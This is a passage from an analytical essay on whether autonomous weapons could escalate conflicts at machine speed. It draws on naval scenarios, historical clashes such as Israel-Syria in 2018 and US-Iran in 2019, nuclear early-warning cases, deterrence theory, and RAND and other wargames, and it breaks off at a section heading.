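Markets can also undo some of the damage. The exchanges cancelled the absurd trades the same day, but the sinking of a ship is irreversible. Falling prices also eventually attract bargain hunters, whose buying pushes prices back up. A fight has no such correction until one side runs out of weapons or decides to stop.

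In other ways, the comparison makes war look faster than it is. An order to sell reaches the exchange almost at once and costs very little, whereas a missile has to fly to its target and the ship can't fire it twice. If the frigate and the patrol ship are 60 kilometres apart, then even when a computer decides to fire in a hundredth of a second, a missile at 900 metres per second takes 67 seconds to arrive, and one at 300 metres per second takes 200 seconds.

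The loop can also run without an impact, as fast as each side detects the other's launches. The frigate's radar can't detect a sea-skimming missile beyond 27.6 kilometres, so the missile flies the first 32.4 kilometres undetected. The table adds that flight time to 6 seconds for tracking and 2 seconds for the response, and assumes that the patrol ship's radar is the same. It compares the ships with other kinds of fight, using k = 1.2 and 60 seconds before humans step in. All the distances and times are assumptions.

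| Type of fight | Seconds per response | Responses in 60 s | Final intensity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ships 60 km apart, missiles at 300 m/s | 116 | 0 | 1 |
| Ships 60 km apart, missiles at 900 m/s | 44 | 1 | 1.2 |
| The same ships, with aircraft overhead that report every launch at once | 2 | 30 | 237, if the missiles last |
| Small attack drones 500 m apart, flying at 50 m/s and replying after each hit | 12 | 5 | 2.5 |
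| Jammers or computer networks that respond automatically | 2 | 30 | 237 |

The sensors on the aircraft in the third row detect launches earlier, which can give officers more time to think. But if a machine returns fire as soon as it detects a launch, earlier detection speeds up the exchange of fire. The sensors also give the machine more chances to mistake a flash of sunlight for a launch.

Ammunition limits the ships' fight. Suppose each ship carries eight anti-ship missiles and answers every salvo with twice as many. After salvos of 1, 2 and 4, the patrol ship needs eight missiles but has only six left. Once it fires those, the doubling ends, with 13 missiles fired in total. That is far fewer than the model's exponential growth would suggest, but it could still sink both ships.

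### The pressure to fire first

Speed can also make escalation more attractive to humans who have plenty of time to decide. NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's warning that a country fighting at machine speed could win a conflict faster, but could also lose it faster. A government that expects to lose if it moves second has a reason to move first, even if it would prefer not to fight.

Let q be the probability that the other side is about to attack. If waiting costs nothing when no attack comes, firing first is the cheaper choice when:

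q > cost of a fight you start / cost of a fight the other side starts

If those losses are 80 and 100, a captain should fire first only if an attack is more than 80% likely. If both sides then get fast weapons whose first salvo would disable most of the opponent's force, so that the loss from starting the fight is only 40, both captains' thresholds fall to 40%. Each must then allow for the other's greater temptation to fire first, which raises both estimates of q. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

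Altmann and Sauer think autonomous swarms would strengthen this incentive because attacking with them puts no soldiers at risk, the drones can be cheap enough to throw away, and a swarm that arrives from many directions at once is hard to stop. They don't think any one of these would change military decisions much, but they argue that the three together give an advantage to whoever attacks first.

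Faster defences have the opposite effect. If automatic interceptors halve the loss from being attacked first, from 100 to 50, the threshold in the second case returns to 80%. Distance also reduces the pressure to fire first. The patrol ship has 67 seconds before the frigate's fastest missile arrives, so if it gets warning of the launch in time, it can fire everything it has before it sinks, and the frigate gains little by going first. The pressure is greatest when the first shot destroys the weapons the other side would have used to fire back, as it might between two swarms a few hundred metres apart.

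In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) warn that machine speed and automation bias could increase the risk of unintended escalation. They also expect that autonomy in nuclear operations, if used well, could give leaders more time in a crisis.

### Why the loop may never start

A defence that only intercepts incoming weapons doesn't contribute to the escalation loop. When Phalanx shoots down a missile, it does no new damage to the side that launched it, so its reaction strength is close to zero. Two ships armed only with automatic interceptors could defend themselves at machine speed without escalating the fight.

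This covers many, but not all, of the automatic weapons in service. Altmann and Sauer point out that some can already fire back at the source of an attack. A system meant only to intercept missiles can also shoot down a crewed aircraft by mistake, as Patriot did in 2003, and the other side would then have an attack to respond to. The frigate's original rule forbade firing at the launcher, which kept the ship out of the escalation loop as long as the machine classified its targets correctly.

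The loop also requires both sides to respond quickly. Altmann and Sauer exclude conflicts in which only one side has autonomous weapons. If the frigate replies in 2 seconds but officers on the patrol ship take 58, each pair of responses takes a minute, and people make every other decision.

Other sceptics doubt that governments would ever delegate so much. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives arguments on both sides. Leaders generally avoid limiting their own options over escalation, and armed forces test their systems strictly because they want weapons that work. Many warnings about AI assume that states will ignore these interests. But he also describes how the fear of losing a conventional war before they can make a reasoned decision could push governments towards riskier arrangements, including for nuclear weapons.

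CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, objects more broadly that common fears about autonomous weapons do not match the technology or overlook that armed forces use weapons as one part of a larger process for applying force. That is a fair criticism of stories in which a machine starts a war alone. However, CNA measures the risk by civilian casualties and friendly fire, and a weapon that causes little of either could still provoke an opponent. The objection is also eight years old, and the drone attacks that Ukrainian investigators describe suggest that some forces now use a much shorter process.

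Keeping humans in the process may not be enough either. In a fictional scenario from NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, a "flash war" between the United States and China kills millions in under two hours, although neither side has fully autonomous weapons. Each side acts in anticipatory self-defence, and leaders authorise the worst of it themselves. The story describes a coherent, slower loop in which people approve each step and the pace of their machines leaves them little time to question it, though fiction isn't evidence that this would happen.

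### Where the loop is most plausible

A loop at machine speed requires responses that arrive almost immediately, are easy to repeat and count as hostile acts under the other side's rule. Cyber operations and electronic warfare come closest to meeting these conditions. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said the Pentagon would delegate authority to machines only in "things that go faster than human reaction time, like cyber or electronic warfare", as Altmann and Sauer quote him. He added that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider. Delegation in these areas makes sense for defence, since a human can't block an attack that lasts milliseconds, but these are also the areas where an exchange could run longest before anyone noticed.

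Electronic warfare is the simplest example. The frigate's jammer detects a hostile radar and jams it. The patrol ship's radar raises its power to overcome the jamming. The frigate's system classifies the stronger signal as a greater threat and jams with more power. Both transmitters soon reach their maximum, so the loop does little harm by itself. It becomes dangerous if either ship's rules treat heavy jamming as a sign of an imminent missile attack.

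Cyber operations have no such power limit, but they may escalate less easily than the table implies. A program that blocks suspicious traffic or disconnects a computer works like an interceptor and gives the attacker nothing new to respond to. The loop requires a program that strikes back, and a serious strike on a well-defended network usually takes long preparation. In an automated exchange, the two sides could therefore use up their prepared attacks quickly, as the two ships use up their missiles.

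The table lists only five responses in a minute for small drones at short range because they take time to reach their targets and their numbers are limited. A swarm that reacts to the other swarm's movements instead of waiting for a hit could respond much faster, and Altmann and Sauer worry most about this case. The autonomous drone attacks reported from Ukraine don't test the idea, because the targets were soldiers, a truck and a petrol station, none of which had an automated rule for firing back.

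Researchers still have little to measure. Horowitz wrote in 2026 that armed forces are too early in adding AI to nuclear systems for anyone to assess its effect on stability from evidence. For conventional forces, two navies could estimate k by connecting their combat systems in a simulator, but each would have to show the other exactly what makes its ships fire.

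## How an automated response spreads to other places, domains and states

The frigate and the patrol ship could intensify their fight without involving anyone else. But warships share radar tracks with aircraft, answer to a fleet headquarters and often sail with allies, so a shot in the strait can trigger reactions far away. Unlike the feedback loop between two forces, this spread doesn't require anyone to overreact. The conflict can reach another sea or bring in another country even if each system in the network responds only once, and mildly.

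An automated response can spread in four ways. An alert from one ship can change the settings of a whole force. A self-defence rule can cover an ally. A force can respond in another domain, for instance with a cyber operation after a shootdown. And a response can harm a third party or damage a system that also serves nuclear forces.

### One alert in a network

Suppose the frigate shares a data network with a surveillance aircraft overhead, an allied destroyer in the same strait and another group of ships from its own navy 2,000 kilometres away. The contact on the frigate's radar is a target drone that has strayed from the other navy's exercise. The steps and times below are assumptions.

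| Time | What happens | What the conflict gains | Who could interrupt it |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 6 s | The frigate's system labels the drone a missile and fires | The first shot between the two navies | The frigate's officer, if there is an override window |
| 7 s | The frigate's system reports a hostile act, which raises the crisis level on every ship in its navy | Nothing visible, but distant ships will now fire more readily | Fleet headquarters, if a person must confirm the change |
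| 15 s | The aircraft reports a coastal radar locking on to the frigate, and the allied destroyer jams it | A new party and a new domain, electronic warfare | The destroyer's captain or the ally's government |
| 60 s | A cyber program, set to run after any attack on the navy, disables the computers behind the radar | Another new domain | The headquarters that controls the program |
| 5 min | The other government finds that the same computers carried warnings for its nuclear forces | A nuclear dimension | Nobody by then, though planners could have checked the target beforehand |
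| 40 min | A ship in the second group shoots down a patrol aircraft | A new place | That ship's officer, or anyone who has lowered the crisis level |

The frigate's officer can interrupt only the first step. If the officer recognises the mistake after 30 seconds and switches off the frigate's rule, the destroyer keeps jamming and the cyber program still runs. To stop them, the network would have to carry the correction as quickly as it carried the alarm, and every system that acted on the alarm would need a rule for what to do when someone withdraws it.

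### When one ship's alert changes every ship's settings

The case for raising the crisis level automatically is that an attack on one ship may be part of a larger one. But ships elsewhere have learned nothing about their own contacts. Suppose another group of ships meets 1,000 harmless contacts an hour. If its normal settings produce one wrong engagement per 100,000 harmless contacts and the looser settings at the higher crisis level produce one per 1,000, the group goes from one wrong engagement every 100 hours to one every hour. That risk might be justified if the reported attack is real, but there is no benefit if it is a false alarm.

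Asking a person to confirm the change would add little risk for distant ships. Even a missile flying at 900 metres per second would take 37 minutes to cover the 2,000 kilometres from the strait, so an officer at headquarters could spend five minutes asking the frigate what it had seen, unless the opponent also had forces near the second group. The officer could also raise the level in the strait alone.

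### Rules that cover an ally

The frigate's rule already protects other parties, because it allows fire at missiles heading for the tankers. A programmer could add an allied warship just as easily, but adding one would be a much bigger political decision. Under the public part of the US Standing Rules of Engagement, only the president or the secretary of defense can authorise the defence of foreign forces. Once they have done so, a delegated rule could apply that permission in a situation they never considered.

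Governments often prefer to wait before committing themselves. When Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, the British foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, promised to stand by the United States but said that Britain would consider any request for military support case by case (United States Institute of Peace [USIP], 2019). With an automatic rule to defend American ships, Britain would have made that decision in advance.

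An opponent may even want the ally to join in. *Dangerous Thresholds* recounts that Iraq tried to escalate the 1991 Gulf War by firing ballistic missiles at Israel, but Israel stayed out. If Israel had automated its retaliation, Iraq could have brought it into the war by firing one missile.

A country can also become a target because it hosts another country's military bases. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 spread to much of the region within days. The Media Line's *Qatar Shoots Down 2 Iranian Warplanes, Joining Arab Nations Against Iran* reports that Iran had attacked nine countries by the third day. Qatar, previously a mediator between Israel and Hamas, shot down two Iranian jets. In a joint statement quoted by Global News (2026), the United States and its Gulf allies reaffirmed their right to self-defence. In May, Iran's Revolutionary Guards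 said they had fired at the air base used for the latest American strikes. They did not give the base's location, but PBS's *US military accuses Iran of ceasefire violation* reports that Kuwait intercepted missiles and drones that day.

These Iranian attacks suggest that the frigate's planners should count the port it sails from and the airfield its aircraft use among the places a shot could put at risk. The attacks were deliberate, so they don't show that automation spreads wars.

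More parties also mean more chances of friendly fire. The American jets lost over Kuwait in March 2026 may be an example that did not involve automatic air defences. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports a claim on Iranian state television that a Kuwaiti fighter shot them down in the confusion of an Iranian raid. The claim comes from men who say they flew the raid and who have an obvious interest in taking credit.

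### Israel, Iran and Syria on 10 February 2018

The clash of 10 February 2018 is a useful example because a new party joined the conflict at almost every step. But people made every important decision, so it is little evidence of how autonomous weapons would behave.

Iran launched a drone from the T-4 air base near Palmyra in Syria. According to The Algemeiner's *Timeline*, Israeli controllers followed it through Jordanian airspace and then for a minute and a half over Israel, until an Apache helicopter shot it down at 4:25 a.m. Iran denied that any of its drones had entered Israel.

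USIP (2018) gives the Israeli military's account of what followed. At 5:34, eight Israeli jets attacked Iranian targets in Syria. Syrian forces fired anti-aircraft missiles and hit one of the jets, an F-16, whose two crew members ejected over Israel. Israel then struck 12 more targets, eight Syrian and four Iranian. These strikes reportedly destroyed half of Syria's active air defences, according to CSIS's *Israel Strikes Iranian, Syrian Assets* (2018).

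A dispute about an Iranian drone became a fight between Israel and Syria because Israel chose targets on Syrian soil and Syria shot back. It also threatened to involve Russia, which had troops in Syria and called any threat to their lives "absolutely unacceptable". Udi Dekel, a former head of strategic planning in the Israeli military, said Israel could have kept the matter very low-profile if it had not lost the F-16. The officers who planned the first strike presumably knew they might lose a jet, but the size of the second strike depended on whether a Syrian missile crew hit one.

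The Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman reported that generals had brought out plans for a huge offensive, and that an angry phone call from Vladimir Putin persuaded Benjamin Netanyahu to cancel it. Business Insider's *Israel was about to get 'a lot more violent' with Syria* treats Dekel's comments as apparent confirmation, but the remarks it quotes explain why Israel's response grew, not why it stopped. In his milder public account of the conversation with Putin, Netanyahu said he had insisted on Israel's right to defend itself and that the two armies would continue to coordinate. Three days later, Crisis Group's *Russia Can Keep the Peace Between Israel and Iran* (2018) argued that the region needed a new understanding of the rules of conflict and that Russia would have to help broker it.

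If Bergman is right, an outsider with influence over one side helped contain the fight, and could do so because the exchange lasted for hours. But time alone did not produce restraint. Israel launched its first strike 69 minutes after it shot down the drone.

### The United States and Iran in June 2019

At about 4 a.m. on 20 June 2019, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone was in its airspace, while the United States said it was over international waters, about 34 kilometres from the nearest Iranian land. They also disagreed about what the shootdown meant. The Guards' commander called it a clear message, but President Trump suspected that someone "loose and stupid" had fired, and Vice President Pence doubted that Iran's top leaders had authorised it.

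American forces prepared to strike three sites that evening. Trump said that he asked how many people would die, was told 150, and stopped the attack ten minutes before it was due because killing that many would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed drone. A senior official said that planes were already in the air, while Trump said that they were not but soon would have been. Either way, the delay gave him time to ask a question that could change the decision.

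Trump did approve a response in another domain. *U.S. struck Iranian military computers after downing of drone* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) cites anonymous officials who said that US Cyber Command disabled computers controlling Iranian rocket and missile launchers that same day. *With Trump's Approval, Pentagon Launched Cyber Strikes Against Iran* (Nakashima, 2019) adds that the operation had been in preparation for weeks or months and that the Pentagon had proposed it after earlier attacks on two oil tankers.

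The cyberattack was horizontal escalation, but it also replaced an airstrike that would probably have killed many people. Moving to another domain can therefore widen a conflict while making it less violent. The attacker can't easily know in advance whether the opponent will see it that way, partly because the effects of a cyberattack are hard to observe. In later reports summarised in *Cyber Week in Review* (Segal, 2019), officials described a different result, the loss of a database that Iran's paramilitary forces used to target tankers. Iran first said that the attack had not worked. According to the same officials, Iran was still trying to restore some systems, including military communications networks, more than two months later.

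A planner could attach a prepared cyber operation to a delegated rule, so that a machine started it whenever a drone was lost. A human approving the operation in June 2019 could consider whether the shootdown was deliberate, whether an airstrike was also coming and whether the target still made sense. A program prepared after the tanker attacks would have none of that information unless someone added it. Segal notes that the Pentagon had recently gained more authority to plan and execute cyberattacks, which had moved some decisions to people further down the chain of command but not to machines.

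### Third parties and shared systems

An automated response can harm people no one meant to involve. The frigate's rule excludes the other state's airspace, but it restricts only where the target is, not where the effects occur. The frigate's jammer could disrupt the navigation of a neutral tanker, and an interceptor that misses could come down on a fishing boat. Humans have the best chance of preventing this before the rule is active, when planners can ask who else uses the water, radio frequencies and computer networks around a likely target.

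The same problem is more dangerous when states use the same radars, satellites or communications links for conventional and nuclear forces. Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that this could put nuclear systems at risk even in a purely conventional war. If the frigate's navy attacks a communications centre that the delegated rule selected only because it was sending orders to an anti-ship missile battery, the other government may conclude that the attack is meant to cut it off from its nuclear weapons.

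### How a faster conventional war could affect nuclear forces

A conventional war could also raise nuclear risks without damaging any nuclear system. Horowitz names two risky arrangements that fear of sudden defeat could make more attractive. One is launch on warning, in which a state fires its missiles when its sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. The other is pre-delegation, in which leaders authorize lower commanders to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions. Both save time in roughly the way the frigate's delegated rule does.

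The false alarm of 1983 shows the weakness of relying on a warning. A Soviet early-warning system called Oko reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned instead of reporting an attack. He had no authority to launch missiles, but he stopped a false alarm from moving up the chain of command to the people who did. The officer who confirms a change in the fleet's crisis level would have a similar job.

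The Soviet Perimeter system was closer to a delegated rule. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. By most accounts, if the system detected a nuclear attack, it notified the General Staff and waited for a response. If none came, it transferred launch authority to local commanders and fired communication rockets that carried the order to strike the United States. On that description, Perimeter transferred authority and sent the order automatically but still relied on commanders in the field.

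Perimeter treated silence as evidence that the leadership could no longer respond. But silence can also mean that a link has failed, much as a contact that ignores the frigate's radio calls may have a broken radio. Requiring signs of a nuclear attack as well reduces the risk of mistaking a failed link for a lost leadership. Even so, it would be unwise to depend on such a rule during a conventional war in which both sides jam and attack communications.

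### Why secure retaliatory forces matter

Horowitz's main argument is that states' willingness to take these risks depends on how much they trust their second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. A state that expects its submarines to survive can wait until it knows whether a warning is real, so it has less reason to automate its warning systems or its response than a state that expects to lose everything in the first attack.

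The firing threshold from the discussion of wrong engagements illustrates this. Let C_F be the harm from launching on a false warning and C_M the harm from waiting when the warning is true. If C_F is 100 and most of the state's weapons would survive, C_M might be only 1, so leaders should launch only if they are more than 99% sure of the attack. If almost nothing would survive and they put C_M at 50, the threshold falls to 67%. The numbers are arbitrary, and many people would reject any threshold for starting a nuclear war, but the threshold falls whenever C_M rises relative to C_F.

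Horowitz finds some support for this in how governments behave. Senior American officials, who have reason to trust their second-strike forces, have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, and in its 2022 nuclear review the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to presidential decisions on nuclear use. Russia has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear systems. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also be more tempted by automation, but he presents this as a prediction to test.

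Geist and Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), based on three RAND workshops in 2017, cites Status-6, a Russian design for a nuclear-armed underwater drone, as a response to Moscow's worries that American strikes and missile defences could defeat its retaliatory forces. Geist and Lohn also argue that what matters is whether a rival believes a tracking system works, and that a system that comes close to finding every missile launcher may be even more dangerous than one that finds them all. Workshop participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could undermine nuclear stability, but not on how or why.

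The frigate's network could add to such fears, because sensors that help it find patrol ships might also detect submarines passing through the strait, including any that carry nuclear missiles. Horowitz doubts that such tracking would be good enough for an attacker to destroy a whole retaliatory force, because underwater sensors have limited power and communications, and mobile launchers on land can move before an attack arrives. That would reassure the other government only if it shared his doubt.

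He also points out that states already plan for the possibility of losing a conventional war, so a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence. This point and leaders' reluctance to limit their own options together give good reason to think the nuclear route is the least likely of the four, though it could do by far the most damage.

### Whether spread is harder to foresee than growth

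Peczeli (2025), a researcher at the Center for Global Security Research, describes Cold War models of escalation as linear and mainly vertical. She expects modern conflicts to cross theatres and domains less predictably, and doubts that states can confine escalation to one theatre or domain. Her claim is about conflict in general, but there is a more specific reason to think it applies to delegated rules.

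A designer can limit vertical escalation by listing the weapons that a system may use. If the frigate's rule allows only interceptors, the designer knows the most force the ship will use without a new human decision, though not how the opponent will respond. Horizontal escalation happens through systems that belong to other people, so the frigate's engineers may not know that the ally has added their ship to its list, or that a cyber unit has set a program to run when the frigate reports an attack.

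Testing each system separately would miss these connections. A network of 12 systems has 66 possible pairs and 220 possible groups of three, not counting the opponent's systems. If each of the four routes independently has a 10% chance of spreading a given incident, the chance that at least one does is 34%. If a different team assessed each route, all four could report a 10% risk without anyone calculating the combined risk.

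It can also be hard to predict how people will interpret the spread of fighting to a new place. During the Vietnam War, North Vietnamese forces made extensive use of neutral Laos and Cambodia before American forces launched major operations there. Morgan and colleagues note in *Dangerous Thresholds* that many people, including in the United States, still saw the American operations as a significant escalation. A rule that permits fire wherever the opponent is already operating might likewise be seen as escalation, even if its author considers it balanced.

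Some parts of horizontal escalation are easier to foresee than vertical growth. Borders are on maps, many alliances rest on published treaties, and a navy can list every system that receives its alerts, but no one can look up how strongly an opponent will react. A headquarters that can see the whole network can therefore foresee spread more easily than an engineer who tests one ship. It would need to know every automatic response that the frigate's alert can trigger, including those that allies control.

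## How opponents read automated actions and what wargames show

How strongly the other navy reacts to a shot depends on what its leaders think the shot meant. When the frigate's system destroys a surveillance drone, they may conclude that somebody ordered the attack, that a commander approved a rule covering this kind of target without deciding anything about this particular drone, or that the machine malfunctioned. The wreckage looks the same in all three cases, but the leaders might retaliate if they think the attack was ordered, and expect only an apology and a repair if they think the machine malfunctioned.

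A malfunction is most likely to look deliberate during a crisis. Suppose the other government thinks that on any given day there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the frigate's government orders an attack on a drone, a 2-in-1,000 chance that a delegated rule causes one to be destroyed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance that a fault does. If it then loses a drone, it should put the chance that its destruction was ordered at 1 in 4. If the frigate's government has just threatened war, the other government might raise its first estimate to 10 in 1,000, and the chance of an order becomes 10 in 13, or 77%.

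An explanation from the frigate's government may not help much. The government might need hours to find out what its own machine did, and one that had ordered the attack would have a motive to blame the software. After the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, the United States insisted it was an accident. Iranian leaders treated it as deliberate, according to The Forge, and Ayatollah Khomeini called it a "barbaric massacre". Yet Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks later, so believing an attack was deliberate doesn't always make a government fight harder.

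### Signals that a machine can miss

The frigate's automated system can also misread the other navy's actions. Suppose a pilot flies a jet low past the ship, 400 metres away and with no missiles under its wings, to show that he could have attacked and chose not to. An officer with a camera might understand the gesture. The delegated rule checks speed, height and whether the path passes within 500 metres, so the ship fires if the classifier also labels the jet a missile.

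Restraint can be even harder to detect when it consists of doing nothing. If the patrol ship's captain lets the loss of a drone pass without a reply, people on the frigate may notice and relax, but the machine keeps its settings until somebody changes them. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020), a RAND study, predicts that machines will be worse than people at understanding the signals involved in deterrence, especially those of de-escalation.

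People also misread and miss signals. The Department of Defense (2014) recorded two examples in a simulation of amphibious warfare. China moved its DF-31 long-range nuclear missiles out of their bases to keep them safe, but the American side took this as a show of resolve and sent ballistic-missile submarines to sea. China later deployed its own submarines as a deliberate signal, but the American side had no intelligence about the move and never noticed it. Machines therefore add to an existing problem. A game in which someone misreads a machine is weak evidence against automation unless people would have done better in the same position.

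### A threat that nobody has to carry out

Deterrence theory also offers an argument for automatic responses. A threat works only if the opponent expects it to be carried out, and the opponent may doubt this when carrying it out would hurt both sides. Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. An automatic response has a similar effect, because once a commander has switched it on, it no longer depends on anyone's willingness to fire.

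Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* lists Schelling's conditions for a successful threat. The threatening side must communicate the threat clearly, put something the opponent values at risk, and make the threat credible. It must also reassure the opponent that compliance will bring safety.

A simple inequality combines these conditions. Suppose the frigate's government warns the other navy not to send jets within 10 kilometres of the convoy. Let G be what that navy would gain by crossing the line, L its loss if the frigate's side responds with force, p₁ the chance of a response if it crosses, and p₀ the chance that the frigate's side attacks it even if it stays outside. The threat deters when:

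(p₁ − p₀) × L > G

Assume G is 20, L is 100 and the frigate's side never attacks jets that stay outside. If the other navy thinks a human captain has only a 10% chance of responding, its expected loss is 10, so it crosses the line. If it knows that a machine will respond 95% of the time, its expected loss is 95, so it stays away.

A secret rule doesn't change this calculation. If the other navy sees only a 5% chance that the automatic rule exists, it puts the overall chance of a response at about 14%, which is still too low to deter it. If it sees a 12% chance, its overall estimate passes 20%, which is enough to deter it. The opponent therefore has to know that the rule may exist, but doesn't have to be sure that it does.

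The machine must also hold its fire when the opponent complies. If it attacks 1 in 100 flights that stay outside the line, a navy that makes 200 such flights has an 87% chance of being attacked at least once. The navy's leaders may reasonably conclude that obeying the warning doesn't keep their pilots safe.

Announcing the rule in detail lets an opponent exploit it. A pilot who knows that the frigate's rule doesn't apply to anything slower than 250 metres per second can approach at 240. The government could announce the distance and keep the sensor settings secret, but the other navy would then know less about which actions will trigger a response.

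Supervision weakens the threat too. If the opponent expects a supervising officer to stop half of the responses, a 95% chance of a response falls to about 48%. The override window gives commanders predictable control, but it also gives them a chance to back down, so a government can't get the full benefit of both control and a credible threat from the same rule.

How much credibility automation adds also depends on what the machine would do. A captain rarely hesitates to shoot down a missile that is about to hit the ship, so automating that decision adds speed but little credibility. Automation adds the most credibility to threats that a sensible person might refuse to carry out, such as nuclear retaliation, but a mistake would also do the most harm in those cases.

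*Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* argues that existing theories of deterrence do not apply once machines are involved. That seems too strong where human leaders still decide whether to take an action that would trigger an automatic response, since they can weigh that response like any other risk. The claim is more plausible when a machine makes the decision, because a threatened loss can't deter a system that doesn't represent that loss.

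### Do automatic threats frighten people?

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested the steering-wheel argument in its most extreme form, with nuclear weapons. In their experiments, British respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia and a Russian threat against NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. Some read an explicit nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out, others read one that humans would carry out, and another group read an ambiguous threat that did not mention nuclear use.

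*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports results for more than 100 members of Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. Automation made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would launch nuclear weapons if NATO intervened. It made the parliamentarians 9 points more likely to support backing down, although on average they did not think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the parliamentarians may have been less sure of their estimates when they couldn't reason with the machine, and that this uncertainty was enough to change some minds.

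They call the effects modest, and the experiment probably makes automation look more persuasive than it would be in a crisis, because respondents were told as fact that the system existed. A real government would have to judge whether Russia was bluffing, and Russia would be very unlikely to hand over its source code as proof. Russia would also have a reason to bluff, since a believable lie would bring the advantage of automation without the danger.

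The threats had drawbacks for the side making them. Schwartz and Horowitz found that an automated threat made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than the ambiguous threat did. The public also thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, while parliamentarians did not. Schwartz and Horowitz advise states not to build such systems and expect that most leaders would refuse to.

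An opponent may also try to disable an automatic response instead of respecting it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in a rival's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with that advantage launched a nuclear attack.

### RAND's game in East Asia

The most detailed wargame about automated forces appears in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Its designers wanted to know whether fights can escalate at machine speed if forces make decisions at that speed. In the scenario, China is the dominant power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it. All four have artificial intelligence and autonomous systems.

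The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, published an account of the moves in December 2020. The table follows that account and adds what each move suggests about the cause of the escalation.

| Move | Result | What drove it |
|---|---|---|
| China declares that it will impose its will on the region. The US launches a cyberattack that cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, a central AI system that advises commanders | Little effect, because the carrier is not very modern | A deliberate American decision |
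| Japan and the US hold exercises around the Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences on fully autonomous settings | China watches and does nothing | A deliberate signal of resolve |
| On AI instructions, China sends one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port | The US can't see the point, and the blockade fails | Misreading of a machine's plan |
| China begins unrestricted submarine warfare and uses AI and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port | An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sinks | A harder Chinese policy and a target with nobody aboard |
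| Japan and the US send anti-submarine forces, and China shoots down their uncrewed aircraft | Japan and the US decide that China has gone too far | Targets with nobody aboard |
| Japan and the US sink a crewed Chinese submarine | The first deaths of the game | A deliberate allied decision |
| China fires missiles at the allied fleets around the islands | Despite the missile defences, the fleets suffer damage and casualties and withdraw, and China declares victory | Retaliation for the deaths |

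The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the lead author, Yuna Wong, recalled that the designers wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. She said the first human deaths "really raised the temperature", and it was a different game afterwards.

Several times, players switched systems to more or less automatic modes to signal resolve. The exercise around the Senkakus shows how hard it is to tell whether this works. China may have held back because of the automatic missile defences, or it may never have meant to attack. In a real crisis, China also couldn't see the ship's setting from outside, so the allies would have to announce it and hope China believed them.

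### How much of the escalation came from speed

One of RAND's main findings is that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Wong said that the machines escalated in ways that humans did not expect and could not manage. The recorded moves support Wong's claim better than the finding about speed. American players did not understand the one-ship blockade, but they had time to puzzle over it, and an equally strange plan from a human staff could have confused them just as much.

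The sinking of the cargo ship and the loss of the anti-submarine aircraft point to a cause of escalation other than speed. China may have thought these attacks carried little risk because nobody would die. The allies replied by sinking a crewed submarine, which made the next reply much harsher. This escalation was inadvertent, but it depended on the two sides' different views of uncrewed targets and would have happened the same way if each decision had taken a day.

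In the account of the game, only missile defence against China's final attack clearly had to happen at machine speed, and the escalation had already occurred by then. The account summarises each move and may leave out exchanges within it, so RAND's designers could have seen effects of speed that the summary doesn't show. Even so, separating speed from the other causes would require a second game with the same forces and slower machines.

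RAND also examined how escalation depends on who makes the decisions and who is physically present in the fight. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND considers escalation least likely, and mistakes least harmful, when humans make most of the decisions and most of the forces are uncrewed. People then have time to reconsider, and losing a machine creates less pressure for revenge. Escalation is most likely when machines make most of the decisions and most of the forces are crewed, because a fast mistake then kills people. The frigate under its delegated rule belongs to the second group, since its machine decides when to fire and its crew could die if the opponent fires back.

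In the game, the allies mostly had human decisions and uncrewed forces, while China mostly had machine decisions and crewed forces. Because China also had more aggressive aims, the comparison can't separate the effect of those aims from the effect of these arrangements. The allies' safer arrangement had a disadvantage, because Japan and the United States spent much of the game reacting while China chose when to escalate.

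RAND also found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because an attacker expects a stronger reaction to deaths. But the game suggested that an ally may not see a switch to uncrewed forces as a weaker commitment to its defence.

### Whether uncrewed targets calm or tempt

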